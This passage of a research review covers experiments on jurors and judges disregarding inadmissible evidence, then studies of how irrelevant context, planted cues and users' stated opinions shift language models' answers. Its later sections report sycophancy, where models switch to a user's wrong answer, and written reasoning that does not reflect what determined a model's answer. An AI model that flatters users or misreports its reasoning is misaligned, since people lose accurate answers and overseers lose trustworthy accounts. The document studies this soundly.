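Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, pooled 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favoured, and an instruction to disregard it did not remove the shift. They describe the remaining effect as small but "quite robust", in a passage quoted by Sklansky (2013) in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*. The effect appeared whether the evidence favoured the defence or the prosecution.

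With prosecution evidence, the remaining effect was larger when the judge gave no reason for excluding it or said it had been obtained illegally. The effect was smaller when the judge said the evidence was unreliable, hearsay or irrelevant, and when the judge reminded jurors at the end of the trial to ignore anything ruled inadmissible. The studies being compared also differed in other ways, so an experiment that changes only the judge's reason is a better test.

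A lawyer who objects to evidence also takes a risk. When the judge overruled the objection and admitted the evidence, the dispute seemed to draw attention to it, and the evidence significantly affected verdicts.

### Unreliable tapes and illegal tapes

Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers varied the judge's reason for excluding evidence in a 1997 experiment that Wistrich and colleagues describe. They asked 81 mock jurors for a verdict on a man charged with murdering his estranged wife and a male neighbour. Without a recorded phone call in which the man made incriminating statements to a friend, the evidence was weak, and 24% of the people who read only that evidence voted guilty. The rest also read about the recording. When the judge admitted it, 79% voted guilty. When the judge excluded it because the police had no warrant, 55% did. When the judge excluded it because the speech was unintelligible,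 24% did, the same share as among those who had not read about it.

A juror learns almost nothing from an inaudible tape, because it is about as likely to exist whether the man is guilty or innocent. The illegal tape is still as strong as proof, because a missing warrant does not change what the man told his friend. The jurors seem to have weighed each tape by its worth as proof and only partly followed the legal rule, since excluding the illegal tape removed just 24 of the 55 percentage points that the admitted tape had added. They disregarded the inaudible tape completely, but this does not show that people can set good evidence aside on command, because the judge's explanation had given them a sound reason to think that tape worthless.

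Each group had about 20 people, so a single vote moved a rate by five points and the exact shares are uncertain. Engel, Golder and Rahal (*Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, 2024) ran a much larger series of preregistered online experiments with 1,432 people in the United States. Participants decided whether a man was guilty of theft or, in some versions, of theft and arson. Evidence from an unauthorized wiretap strongly increased guilty verdicts.

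Engel and colleagues then tried four remedies. One group of participants received a plain order to ignore the wiretap. A second read an instruction that described how hard this was and encouraged them to neutralize the wiretap's influence. A third read an instruction that stressed why ignoring it mattered for a fair trial. The fourth could earn a bonus by giving the same verdict as the majority of people who had never heard the wiretap. The remedies reduced the bias but did not remove it.

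In the same experiments, participants were never significantly more likely to find the defendant guilty after learning that he had an earlier conviction, the kind of evidence at issue in *Old Chief*. Engel and colleagues had originally planned to test remedies for the bias they expected from this evidence, and they added the wiretap only after repeated attempts found no such bias.

### Evidence for acquittal

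In most of these experiments the inadmissible evidence hurts the defendant. Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981), in *Inadmissible Evidence and Juror Verdicts*, also tested inadmissible evidence that helps the defendant. They showed 288 junior-college students a videotaped trial of a man accused of robbing a liquor store and murdering its owner. The tape contained inadmissible evidence for conviction, inadmissible evidence for acquittal, or neither. The students gave individual verdicts, then deliberated in groups of six and reached group verdicts.

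Students who heard the inadmissible evidence for acquittal convicted less often than the others. The inadmissible evidence for conviction made no significant difference. Thompson and colleagues did not know why only the evidence that helped the defendant had a significant effect. A reluctance to convict someone who might be innocent would fit the result, but it cannot be a general rule, because the illegal tape in Kassin and Sommers's experiment favoured conviction and still affected verdicts. Steblay and colleagues also found lasting effects from both kinds of evidence.

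The students misjudged what had influenced them. Those who heard the evidence for conviction thought it had affected their verdicts, although the conviction rate had barely changed. The evidence for acquittal did affect the verdicts of those who heard it, but they thought it had not. Jurors may therefore be sincere but wrong when they tell a judge whether they can put something out of their minds.

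### Sitting judges

Judges know why the exclusionary rules exist and have practice in applying them. But they hear far more inadmissible material than jurors do, and most of them decide alone. Before 2005, only one experiment had tested judges. In that experiment, Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos found in 1994 that evidence of repairs made after an accident influenced judges about as much as it influenced ordinary adults, even though another judge had supposedly ruled it inadmissible.

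Wistrich and colleagues recruited 265 sitting judges at five judicial conferences and wrote seven cases. For each case, some judges read a version without the barred information and others read the same version with it added. Both groups then decided the same question, such as what verdict to reach or how much to award in damages.

One case concerned a 31-year-old teacher who lost his right arm when a delivery company's truck hit him. The company admitted fault, so the judge only had to set the damages. The judge had led settlement talks before the trial, and the materials pointed out that such talks are inadmissible. Judges who learned that the teacher had offered to settle for $175,000 awarded an average of $612,000, compared with $1,396,000 among judges who heard no figure. In a separate comparison, judges who learned of a $10 million demand awarded an average of $2,210,000, compared with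 $808,000 among those who heard no figure. The median award was $500,000 with the low demand and $600,000 without it, and $1 million with the high demand and $700,000 without it, so a few extreme awards did not produce these gaps.

The result resembles anchoring, but a settlement demand may not be entirely arbitrary. A plaintiff who would accept $175,000 may know that his claim is weak. The judges should still have ignored the demand, because courts exclude such demands mainly to let the parties negotiate frankly.

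The judges also failed to ignore a client's privileged conversation with a lawyer, the sexual history of an alleged rape victim, a plaintiff's criminal record, and facts that the government had promised not to use at sentencing. Some of the judges had ruled this information inadmissible themselves. Spamann and Klöhn's experiment on judges' sympathy for defendants tested a different influence, because no ruling on evidence can keep a judge from seeing who the defendant is.

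In two cases the judges did ignore what they had learned. Knowing what a search had turned up did not sway their decision about whether the police had enough grounds for it. They also set aside a confession that police had obtained after the suspect asked for a lawyer. *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), a blog post about the study, reports that 17.7% of judges convicted without the confession and 20.7% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The groups had only about 50 judges each, so the experiment could have missed a real effect of ten points. Even so, a confession is powerful evidence, and judges who were free to use it would surely have convicted much more often than one time in five.

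Wistrich and colleagues note that both successes directly involved constitutional rights. Judges may take constitutional rules more seriously, or they may have more practice suppressing confessions and reviewing searches. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Wistrich and colleagues recommend that a judge who supervises settlement talks should not go on to decide the case.

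### Why people fail to disregard evidence

Some jurors may not want to obey the instruction to disregard evidence, because they care more about reaching the true verdict than about following the rule. Kassin and Sommers's result fits this explanation well, as does a 1973 experiment by Stanley Sue and colleagues. In that experiment, an excluded recording affected verdicts when the other evidence was weak but not when it was strong enough to settle the case. Jeffrey Kerwin and David Shaffer found in 1994 that jurors who deliberated followed an instruction to disregard when they voted, but it didn't change their private beliefs about guilt.

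Two results suggest that motive is only part of the explanation. In the liquor-store trial, Thompson and colleagues had the judge stress either the defendant's rights or the importance of an accurate verdict, and the emphasis made no difference. Engel and colleagues paid people to answer as if they had never heard the wiretap, but the bias remained. The payment should have removed it if people were only unwilling to disregard the evidence.

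Another explanation is reactance, the tendency to resist a threat to one's freedom by doing the forbidden thing. It would account for instructions that backfire. In a study published in 1959, Dale Broeder played a recorded trial about a car accident to 30 mock juries. They awarded the injured passenger an average of $33,000 when they heard that the driver had no insurance and $37,000 when they heard that he did. When the judge told them to disregard the insurance, the average rose to $46,000.

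If reactance is the cause, a sterner instruction should make jurors rely more on the barred evidence, but the findings are divided. Sharon Wolf and David Montgomery found in 1977 that mock jurors ignored police testimony when the judge only ruled it inadmissible, but not when the judge also admonished them to ignore it. Linda Demaine found in 2008 that an elaborate instruction worked where a minimal one failed. Sklansky notes that the judge in Wolf and Montgomery's study gave a bizarre reason for excluding the testimony, that a stakeout "did not legally extend" to what the officer had seen of the defendant. People may resist an order mainly when it seems arbitrary, which would also explain why giving a sensible reason often helps.

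Instructions to disregard evidence could also backfire without any resentment. To suppress a thought, people have to keep checking that they are not thinking it, and the checking brings the thought back. Psychologists call this an ironic process. Daniel Wegner and colleagues told students not to think of a white bear, and the students reported thinking of one more than once a minute. When they were later free to think about anything, they reported more thoughts of white bears than before. This account fits Broeder's result as well as reactance does. Distraction could help distinguish the two, since an ironic process should cause the most rebound when people have other demands on their attention. Wistrich and colleagues conclude from the research that people find it easier to disregard information when their minds are less busy.

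Sklansky objects that the white bear experiment is about forgetting, which judges do not ask jurors to do. A juror can remember a confession and still not base a verdict on it. Telling a language model to ignore a document raises the same question of whether it can avoid relying on information it still has.

The last explanation is that barred evidence changes how people see everything else. Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to tell real suicide notes from fakes and gave them invented scores. Even after learning that the scores were meaningless, students given high scores expected to do well at the real task, and those given low scores expected to do badly. Many had already found reasons for their supposed results, and they still had those reasons after the scores were withdrawn. One woman, for example, had put her success down to her enjoyment of Sylvia Plath, a poet who killed herself.

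Jonathan Golding and Jerry Hauselt (1994) found something similar with gossip. They asked students to rate how nice a teaching assistant was on a scale from one to ten. Students who had heard nothing bad about her gave an average of 9.33, and those who had heard a damaging story gave 6.58. When the person who told the story then asked them to forget it because "I probably shouldn't have told you those things", the average was 6.71. When the person instead explained that the story was about someone else, the average was 8.09. As with the tapes, a reason to disbelieve the information worked much better than a request to ignore it. But almost half of the damage remained after the correction, even though the story was not about her.

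If this explanation holds for trials, barred evidence should change how strong the admissible evidence seems. Thompson and colleagues asked their mock jurors to evaluate the admissible evidence, and the barred evidence made no difference to their answers. This counts against reinterpretation in that trial, but not decisively, because the same jurors had little insight into what had influenced them.

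### Four remedies at once

Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, tested four remedies drawn from this research. In their invented case, a man who had shot someone in a bar fight claimed self-defence, and jurors heard about an old conviction of his that they were supposed to ignore. Some jurors promised at the start to disregard anything inadmissible, and some advised future jurors on how to do so. In some versions the judge explained that old convictions are less relevant than recent ones, and in some the defence lawyer suggested that the prosecution had mentioned the conviction because its case was weak.

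The first study tried all 16 combinations of these remedies on 322 people. No remedy had a significant effect alone. The only significant result was for all four together. An estimated 60% of jurors who received all four voted not guilty, compared with 48% of those who received none. This is weak evidence, because the researchers ran 15 tests without correcting for how many they ran. Even if no remedy or combination had any effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be more than 50%.

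A second study, with 624 people, compared the full package with the ordinary instruction. Of the people who never heard about the conviction, 43.5% voted guilty. The rate was 44.7% among those who heard about it without any objection, 46.5% among those the judge told to disregard it, and 37.2% among those who received the instruction and all four remedies. The difference between the last two groups was just significant on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction (p = 0.049). It was not significant on the usual two-sided test (p = 0.098), and neither was the overall comparison of the four groups.

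A larger problem is that hearing about the conviction raised the rate of guilty verdicts by only about one percentage point, much as in Engel and colleagues' experiments, so there was almost no bias to remove. The package of remedies brought the rate below that of people who had never heard about the conviction. If that drop is real, the remedies made jurors more reluctant to convict in general. The defence lawyer's remark that the prosecution's case was weak could have done this without helping anyone disregard the conviction, because the remark is itself an argument for acquittal.

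### Sklansky's defence of instructions

Sklansky thinks the usual pessimism about evidentiary instructions is exaggerated. He tabulates 33 mock-jury studies and finds that instructions worked in some, failed in others and occasionally backfired, with hardly any specific result replicated. In one study, jurors ignored an earlier conviction only when the judge gave no legal explanation, although the usual advice is to give one.

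He also argues that many of the experiments were poor tests. Some compared instructed jurors only with people who had never heard the evidence. That design can show that an instruction works imperfectly, but not whether it helps, because no group heard the evidence without the instruction. Most studies had no deliberation, although deliberating jurors remind each other to ignore barred evidence and generally follow instructions better. Researchers have also mistaken the lack of a statistically significant effect for proof of no effect.

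Some instructions would have done little even if jurors had followed them. In a 1995 experiment by Edith Greene and Mary Dodge, the judge told jurors to use a defendant's earlier case only to help identify the bank robber. A juror could follow this instruction exactly and still reason that a man who had offended before was probably the robber, which is the inference the law is trying to prevent.

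Sklansky suspects that publication bias has made instructions to disregard evidence look less effective than they are, because psychologists expected them to fail and enjoyed correcting the law. As an example of how the evidence has been misread, he cites a 1973 study from the London School of Economics. It reported that learning of a similar earlier conviction made mock jurors more likely to convict, and that an instruction to disregard the conviction completely removed this effect in both a rape case and a theft case. Later authors variously said that the instruction had worked in only one of the cases, only slightly, or not at all. This shows careless citation, but it doesn't show how many successful experiments went unpublished.

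Critics of instructions to disregard evidence rely on some of the same research as Sklansky. *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* reproduces part of a legal brief about a recorded interrogation in which a detective tells the suspect, "We're quite confident we have the right person here." The brief argues that courts should cut such remarks from the recording because an instruction could not make jurors ignore them. It cites Steblay and colleagues, who concluded that instructions do not effectively eliminate the use of inadmissible evidence. Sklansky reads the same analysis as showing that instructions reduce the influence of such evidence and that the remaining effect is modest.

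The findings support both statements, and the dispute is about how well an instruction has to work. Sklansky judges an instruction by whether the remaining error adds much to the mistakes that happen in trials anyway. This is reasonable for evidence that courts exclude to improve accuracy. He applies the same standard to confidentiality rules, arguing that people will still confide in their lawyers if a leak has only a limited effect. That may be true of clients in general, but it does little for a client whose case was decided by the leak.

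Mock trials are an imperfect guide to real ones. Nobody goes to prison, and participants in Sandberg and colleagues' second study spent an average of about eight minutes on the task. According to Sklansky, comparisons of real and mock jurors have found no major, consistent difference in how they reason. A more serious concern is that researchers often design the case to be evenly balanced, so a small influence changes many verdicts. The same influence may change none in a trial with strong evidence on one side.

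### Worthless details and the dilution effect

The barred evidence in these experiments usually pointed toward a verdict. Irrelevant details can also distort a judgment, by leading people to give less weight to good evidence. Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Richard Lemley described this dilution effect in 1981. Suppose a fingerprint has brought a juror to odds of 4 to 1 that the defendant is guilty, and the juror then hears that the defendant has two brothers and drives a grey car. These facts have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds should stay at 4 to 1, but under dilution the juror's odds move back toward even.

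It is hard to be sure that a personal detail is worthless, because people may see a connection the experimenter did not intend. Tasks with coloured balls avoid this problem. Participants learn the contents of two urns, see balls drawn from one of them and judge which urn it is. A colour equally common in both urns has a ratio of exactly 1. In 1977 Michael Troutman and James Shanteau found that such neutral draws pulled people's estimates toward 50%. In 2004 Christine LaBella and Derek Koehler could not reproduce this dilution when people revised their estimates step by step, because participants largely ignored the neutral evidence.

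*Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the way worthless evidence is presented matters. Participants repeatedly stated how likely it was that one of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. Some clues named a suspect. Others described the investigation without mentioning either man, and participants knew that these were equally likely whoever was guilty. A second group saw the same story with each worthless clue replaced by a message that there was no new information. A third group solved the same problem with urns, where white balls were the worthless signals.

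Many participants responded to a worthless clue by going back to exactly 50%, even when the earlier evidence had strongly favoured one suspect. Albertazzi and colleagues call this a belief reset. A person who goes from 80% to 50% discards 6 decibans of good evidence.

| After a worthless signal | Story with worthless clues | Urns | Story with "no new information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people changed their estimate | 76.3% | 63.6% | 61.7% |
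| Average change, in percentage points | 14.2 | 10.3 | 5.1 |
| People whose answers best fit a rule of resetting | 36.7% | 21.6% | 8.9% |
| People whose answers best fit a rule of not changing | 46.9% | 65.5% | 83.0% |

People often adjusted their estimates even when the message said that nothing new had happened, so the worthless clues did not cause all of the movement. The difference between the two versions of the story isolates the effect of the clues, which is large. Resets were also more common with the story than with the urns, perhaps because people expect each detail of a story to matter. This may help to explain why LaBella and Koehler's participants, who worked with urns, were so little affected, though it does not explain why Troutman and Shanteau's participants were affected.

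In simulations based on these results, resets made beliefs less accurate and greatly increased how much evidence people needed before they were confident enough to act. Someone who wants to delay a conclusion could exploit this by introducing true but irrelevant details, and checking each statement for truth would not catch the tactic. Replacing the irrelevant details with an explicit statement that there was nothing new nearly eliminated the resets, which supports the legal practice of keeping irrelevant facts out even when they favour neither side.

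## How irrelevant material in the context lowers a model's accuracy

A distractor is text in a model's context that does not bear on the question, such as the story about the user's father in the Titan prompt. Early tests used school arithmetic problems. In 2023 Freda Shi and colleagues added plausible but irrelevant sentences to such problems in a collection called GSM-IC, and accuracy fell significantly even for the best models of the time, according to *GSM-SEM* (2026). In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced GSM-NoOp, which adds a clause that should not affect the calculation. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and they concluded that models solve these problems by matching patterns instead of reasoning. For example, a problem might say that Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and that she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, which earns her $18. If the problem added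 that five of the eggs she sells are smaller than average, a model might subtract them and answer $8.

The GSM-NoOp problems are not public, so Qu and Gomes (2026) re-created them for *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* and tested Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024. They also wrote a control version of each problem, which mentioned the same extra number in a harmless description. They analysed 346 pairs in which the model solved the control but failed the GSM-NoOp version. In these pairs, the errors came from wording that made the number look like part of the calculation, not from the number alone.

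### NoisyBench

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested distractors on a wider range of tasks. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, has 2,766 questions from 11 existing datasets. Three test question answering from supplied documents, three test reasoning in mathematics, science and logic, and two consist of simulated customer-service jobs that require software tools. The other three are multiple-choice tests for social bias, self-preservation and self-awareness.

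Each model received every question under four conditions: with no distractor, with random documents, with an unrelated chat history, and with a "hard negative", a text that resembles the question but does not help to answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the hard negatives, while those for the document tasks came with the original datasets. Lee and colleagues discarded any hard negative that changed the correct answer or revealed it.

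The table shows each model's average score without distractors and the percentage by which each distractor lowered it. All seven models date from 2025.

| Model | Average, no distractor | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negative | Hard negative, ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | −9.0% | −19.6% | −38.3% | −29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | −7.6% | −19.3% | −35.4% | −26% |
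| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | −25.3% | −17.9% | −34.2% | −25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | −15.1% | −23.8% | −30.3% | −21% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | −15.2% | −16.1% | −40.5% | −36% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | −22.6% | −20.4% | −43.9% | −36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | −64.2% | −29.2% | −80.6% | −45% |

Lee and colleagues average the 11 scores with a harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

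harmonic mean = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

Low scores pull this average down sharply. Scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary mean of 50 but a harmonic mean of 18. A model must therefore do well on every task to score highly, but a large drop on one task has an outsized effect. Much of the 80.6% fall in the bottom row comes from a single customer-service score that dropped from 10.2 to 0.8. The last column shows the ordinary mean of the same scores, where every fall is smaller but still large.

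The drop in accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics, but from 84.0 to 33.0 on one document task and from 74.8 to 25.2 on customer service for a shop. Scoring may account for some of this difference, because on most tasks a question counts as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, while the customer-service tasks require every attempt to succeed.

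On BBQ, a test of social bias, hard negatives lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0 to 33.7. Lee and colleagues attribute these drops to random material, but their results table lists them under hard negatives. Random documents lowered the two scores only to 90.0 and 87.0. A lower score also means more wrong answers, not necessarily more prejudiced ones. The self-preservation test gives clearer evidence that random text can disrupt a model's behavior, since an unrelated chat history lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.4 to 53.7.

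### Whether a hard negative deserves attention

Distractors lowered accuracy more when they more closely resembled the question. Lee and colleagues used a separate language model to score how similar in meaning each distractor was to its question, then sorted the pairs into five groups by similarity. Accuracy fell from the least similar group to the most similar, while reasoning traces grew longer. Longer distractors did not lead to longer output, so the extra reasoning was not just due to having more text to read. In a smaller test, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, found that documents on a related topic lowered Gemma 3 27B's scores on two-step questions more than unrelated documents did.

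One could object that the model is behaving sensibly, since people seldom attach a document to a question for no reason, and school arithmetic problems seldom contain numbers that the solution does not need. A model that treats the material in its context as relevant will usually be right. Albertazzi and colleagues' participants may likewise have expected the clues in a story to matter.

The objection justifies spending time on a hard negative, but it does not justify changing the answer after reading it if the text really has a likelihood ratio of 1. Some of the hard negatives may not meet that condition. Lee and colleagues checked that each one left the correct answer unchanged, which is a weaker requirement than having no value as evidence. They also describe the hard negatives for one set of science questions as "conflicting". A credible passage that supports a wrong answer is misleading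 evidence, and it should move the model somewhat towards that answer. Part of the 38% fall for Gemini 2.5 Pro may therefore come from following misleading evidence. The objection applies much less to the results for random documents, which lowered the same model's average by 9%.

### Text that could not look relevant

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed thousands of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks and tested newer models, mostly with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1.

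These small averages hid larger changes on individual questions. If the nonsense lowers a model's chance of answering one question correctly from 90% to 50% and raises its chance on another from 50% to 90%, average accuracy stays the same, although each question has moved by 40 points. Zhang and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question with the nonsense and 20 without, so they could detect such changes. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the worst-affected tenth of questions lost an average of 10 points for GPT-5.5, 26 for GPT-5.4 and 47 for Mistral Large 3. Chance alone would make some questions look worse, so they estimated that loss and subtracted it.

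The affected questions differed between models, so a developer could not find one model's vulnerable questions by testing another. A model's accuracy was somewhat more likely to change on questions it was already unsure about, but its uncertainty did not predict whether accuracy would rise or fall. Even if average accuracy stayed stable, users who asked the affected questions could get worse answers.

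Much of the difference between these small average losses and the noticeable harm from random documents in NoisyBench comes from the choice of tasks. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-120b, which appears in both studies, lost 2.9 points with random documents in NoisyBench and 2.1 points with the nonsense words. Its larger losses in NoisyBench came from other tasks, including 35 points on the self-preservation test and 11 on one of the document tasks. Exam questions seem less vulnerable than tasks in which the model has to search its context for the answer or describe its own inclinations.

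Even short irrelevant text can have an effect. Zhang and colleagues found some instability with only ten tokens, the words or word-parts that a model reads. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intrusion Pathway* that putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the score for "Berlin", though the added sentence names no other city. They tested five small open models without the further training that turns a model into an assistant.

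### Longer reasoning

Lee and colleagues conclude that more reasoning often lowers accuracy when distractors are present. Wrong answers tend to come with long traces, but this does not prove their conclusion, because a difficult question can cause both. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (Bae, Ok and colleagues, 2025) accounts for difficulty by comparing answers to the same question. The researchers sampled five answers to each question from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, ranked them by length, and calculated accuracy at each rank. When they added irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems, the models reasoned for longer and the longer answers were less accurate. Aryo Gema and colleagues had reported the same pattern in 2025 for models that read only text.

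Even this comparison does not show that length itself causes the harm, because a model that has gone wrong may write more while trying to recover. Zhang and colleagues changed the amount of reasoning directly, and some reasoning clearly helped. When they told GPT-4.1 to think step by step, the loss on the worst tenth of MMLU-Pro questions fell from 19.7 points to 6.4. Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to a low setting also sharply reduced its instability, but going from medium to high did not reduce the worst losses of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

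These results are compatible. Reasoning gives a model a chance to identify a passage as irrelevant before it answers. But it also gives a distractor more chances to affect the answer, and an unusually long trace may be a sign that this has happened. The nonsense caused almost no arithmetic slips by GPT-5.4 at high effort, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

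Agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in several steps, can be distracted at each step. Lee and colleagues found that giving reasoning models tools such as a document search and a calculator improved results when the context was clean. With any of the three kinds of distractor, the agents did worse than the same models without tools. Lee and colleagues suggest that agents trust tool results too readily, carry early mistakes into later steps, and run further searches that bring in more irrelevant text. Their experiment does not separate these causes, but the number of steps alone could have a large effect. If a distractor had a 5% chance of causing an unrecoverable error at each step, a 20-step task would fail 64% of the time.

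### Distractors in images

Models that read images are a useful comparison because experimenters can add an irrelevant object to an image without hiding anything the model needs to see. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, added such objects to 506 charts, diagrams and photographs. Human reviewers checked that each addition was plausible, factually correct and irrelevant to the question.

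The additions lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 81.6% to 78.1% and GPT-4o's from 76.7% to 69.2%. Sun and colleagues also compared open models with versions of them given extra training in reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL lost 6.3 points, while its five reasoning versions lost between 8.1 and 12.8. Qwen3-VL lost 1.2 points, and its reasoning version lost 4.0. The reasoning versions held up about as well as the originals when the pictures were instead damaged with blur, noise and similar defects, so their weakness was specific to distractors that carry meaning.

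The models often used the distractors as support for wrong answers. GPT-5 mentioned the added item in 53% of its wrong answers but only 9% of its correct ones. The distractor cannot have caused all of those errors, since GPT-5 got 18% of the unedited images wrong. Bae and colleagues found more direct evidence by adding objects to photographs and asking models to name the main subject. Qwen3-VL's accuracy was above 97% when fewer than a fifth of the visual features in its reasoning trace belonged to the added objects, and close to zero when more than half did. Accuracy improved when they prevented the model from drawing on the distractor's features in the trace as it wrote its answer, so what it had written about the distractor was contributing to the errors.

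Objects that suggested a different answer, such as a birdcage beside a vehicle, lowered accuracy the most in these photographs. Unlike irrelevant sentences, added objects did not make the model's reasoning longer, so the length of the reasoning is not a reliable sign that the model was distracted.

### Morally irrelevant details

Distractors can also shift judgments that have no answer key. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 30 short narratives and 30 images with pleasant, neutral or unpleasant content, such as a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They placed these before moral questions and measured how the model's probability for each answer changed. Their main tests used three small open models and GPT-4.1, and the effects were smaller on GPT-4.1.

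In dilemmas where both options broke a moral rule, the narratives changed the probability of choosing a given action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. In cases with a clearly better option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run accident, the unpleasant narratives lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing that option by 30 points.

The unpleasantness of the narratives explains only part of this drop. Models were at most about 9 points less likely to choose the better option after an unpleasant narrative than after a neutral one, so at least 20 points of Llama's 30-point drop must have come from adding a narrative of any kind. Emotional content mattered far more when Gemma 3 4B judged other people's everyday behaviour. It was 48 points more likely to call an action wrong after an unpleasant narrative than with no narrative, and 53 points more likely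 than after a neutral one.

Telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant circumstances did not reliably help, and it increased the effect in two of the model families. Switching on reasoning made little difference for Qwen3 4B. In one trace, the model wrote that an earlier experience with a messy roommate "might influence their decision", and used this to predict what the person would do.

That is a reasonable inference about behaviour, but the prompt asked for a choice between two actions. The same detail can be evidence for a prediction and irrelevant to a moral choice, so a model has to work out which question it is answering before it can tell which details are distractors. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that people may also disagree about which details are morally irrelevant. They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from an ordinary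 duty. Few people would accept a bad smell earlier in the day as an excuse, especially for not helping someone who has been hit by a car.

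## How planted cues and users' opinions move a model's answers

Unlike a story about a user's father, a cue points to a particular answer, but it gives no valid evidence for that answer. For example, a user might add "I think the answer is B" to a question. Experimenters who plant a cue know which answer it favours, so they can measure its influence directly.

### The paired test

To measure a cue's effect, researchers ask a model the same question with and without the cue and compare how often it gives the answer the cue suggests. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, give the example of a model that chooses the cued option in 5% of its answers without the cue and 40% with it, an effect of 35 percentage points. The uncued question is a control, because a model that agrees with a user may have reached the same answer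 independently. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) therefore defines sycophancy as a change of answer caused by the user's stated belief, not as agreement itself.

Many studies count flips, cases where a model answers correctly without the cue but switches to the wrong option that the cue favours. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) also measures how much the cue raises the probability of that option.

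Models often answer the same question differently on different runs, so some answers would change without any cue. Imran and colleagues count switches toward and away from the cued option separately, so that the two cannot cancel out. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) measured the variation between runs by repeating their uncued questions in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. The rates changed by 1.1 to 2.5 points on average, far less than they did with cues.

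Results also depend on the form of the answer. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B switched from a correct answer to a user's wrong one 4.7% of the time on multiple-choice questions, but 35.6% of the time when it answered in its own words. Multiple-choice tests, which most researchers use because they need no judge to score them, may understate the problem for some models.

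### The standard cues

Many recent tests draw on a collection of cues by James Chua and colleagues. The main types would look like this in the Titan prompt:

| Cue | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggested answer | The user writes "I think the answer is B." |
| Planted earlier answer | The conversation contains an invented turn in which the model has already answered B. |
| Distractor fact | The user mentions that natural gas is mostly methane. |
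| Distractor argument | The user argues that methane must be right because it is the simplest hydrocarbon. |
| Mislabelled example | The same question appears earlier as a worked example, with B marked correct. |

These cues differ in their worth as evidence. The fact about natural gas has a likelihood ratio of about 1. A planted earlier answer should add little, because the model can reconsider the question with the same information. But a worked example would be strong evidence if the person who wrote the prompt usually labels examples correctly. When a mislabelled example flips the model's answer, the new answer is wrong according to the answer key, but it may be a reasonable response to the prompt.

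Two papers from 2023 shaped this research. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning often doesn't reflect what determined its answer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied how models respond to users' views and objections, and found that human raters and the models that imitate them tend to prefer answers that agree with the user.

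Effects in current studies range from slight to nearly total. Gupta and colleagues tested four of the five cues, leaving out the distractor argument, on open models trained as assistants. The models changed their answers to between 4% and 98% of the questions they had answered correctly, depending on the model and the cue. These were mostly 2024 models, and they answered without reasoning first.

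Blandfort and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, on moral choices and questions about social bias. Short cues changed how often the models chose an option by 12 to 18 percentage points on average. In an extreme case, DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning chose one age group 47% of the time. Adding one sentence about whom a "helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would favour raised this to 95% or lowered it to 2%, depending on which group the sentence named. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao were less likely to keep a correct answer when the user stated a wrong belief than when the user stated a correct one. The difference was smallest for DeepSeek.

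### Two explanations of sycophancy

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that training on human ratings teaches models to seek approval. If so, a claim should influence a model more when it comes from the user than from anyone else, and less when the user will not see the answer. Sycophancy should also appear mainly after a developer trains the model on human preferences.

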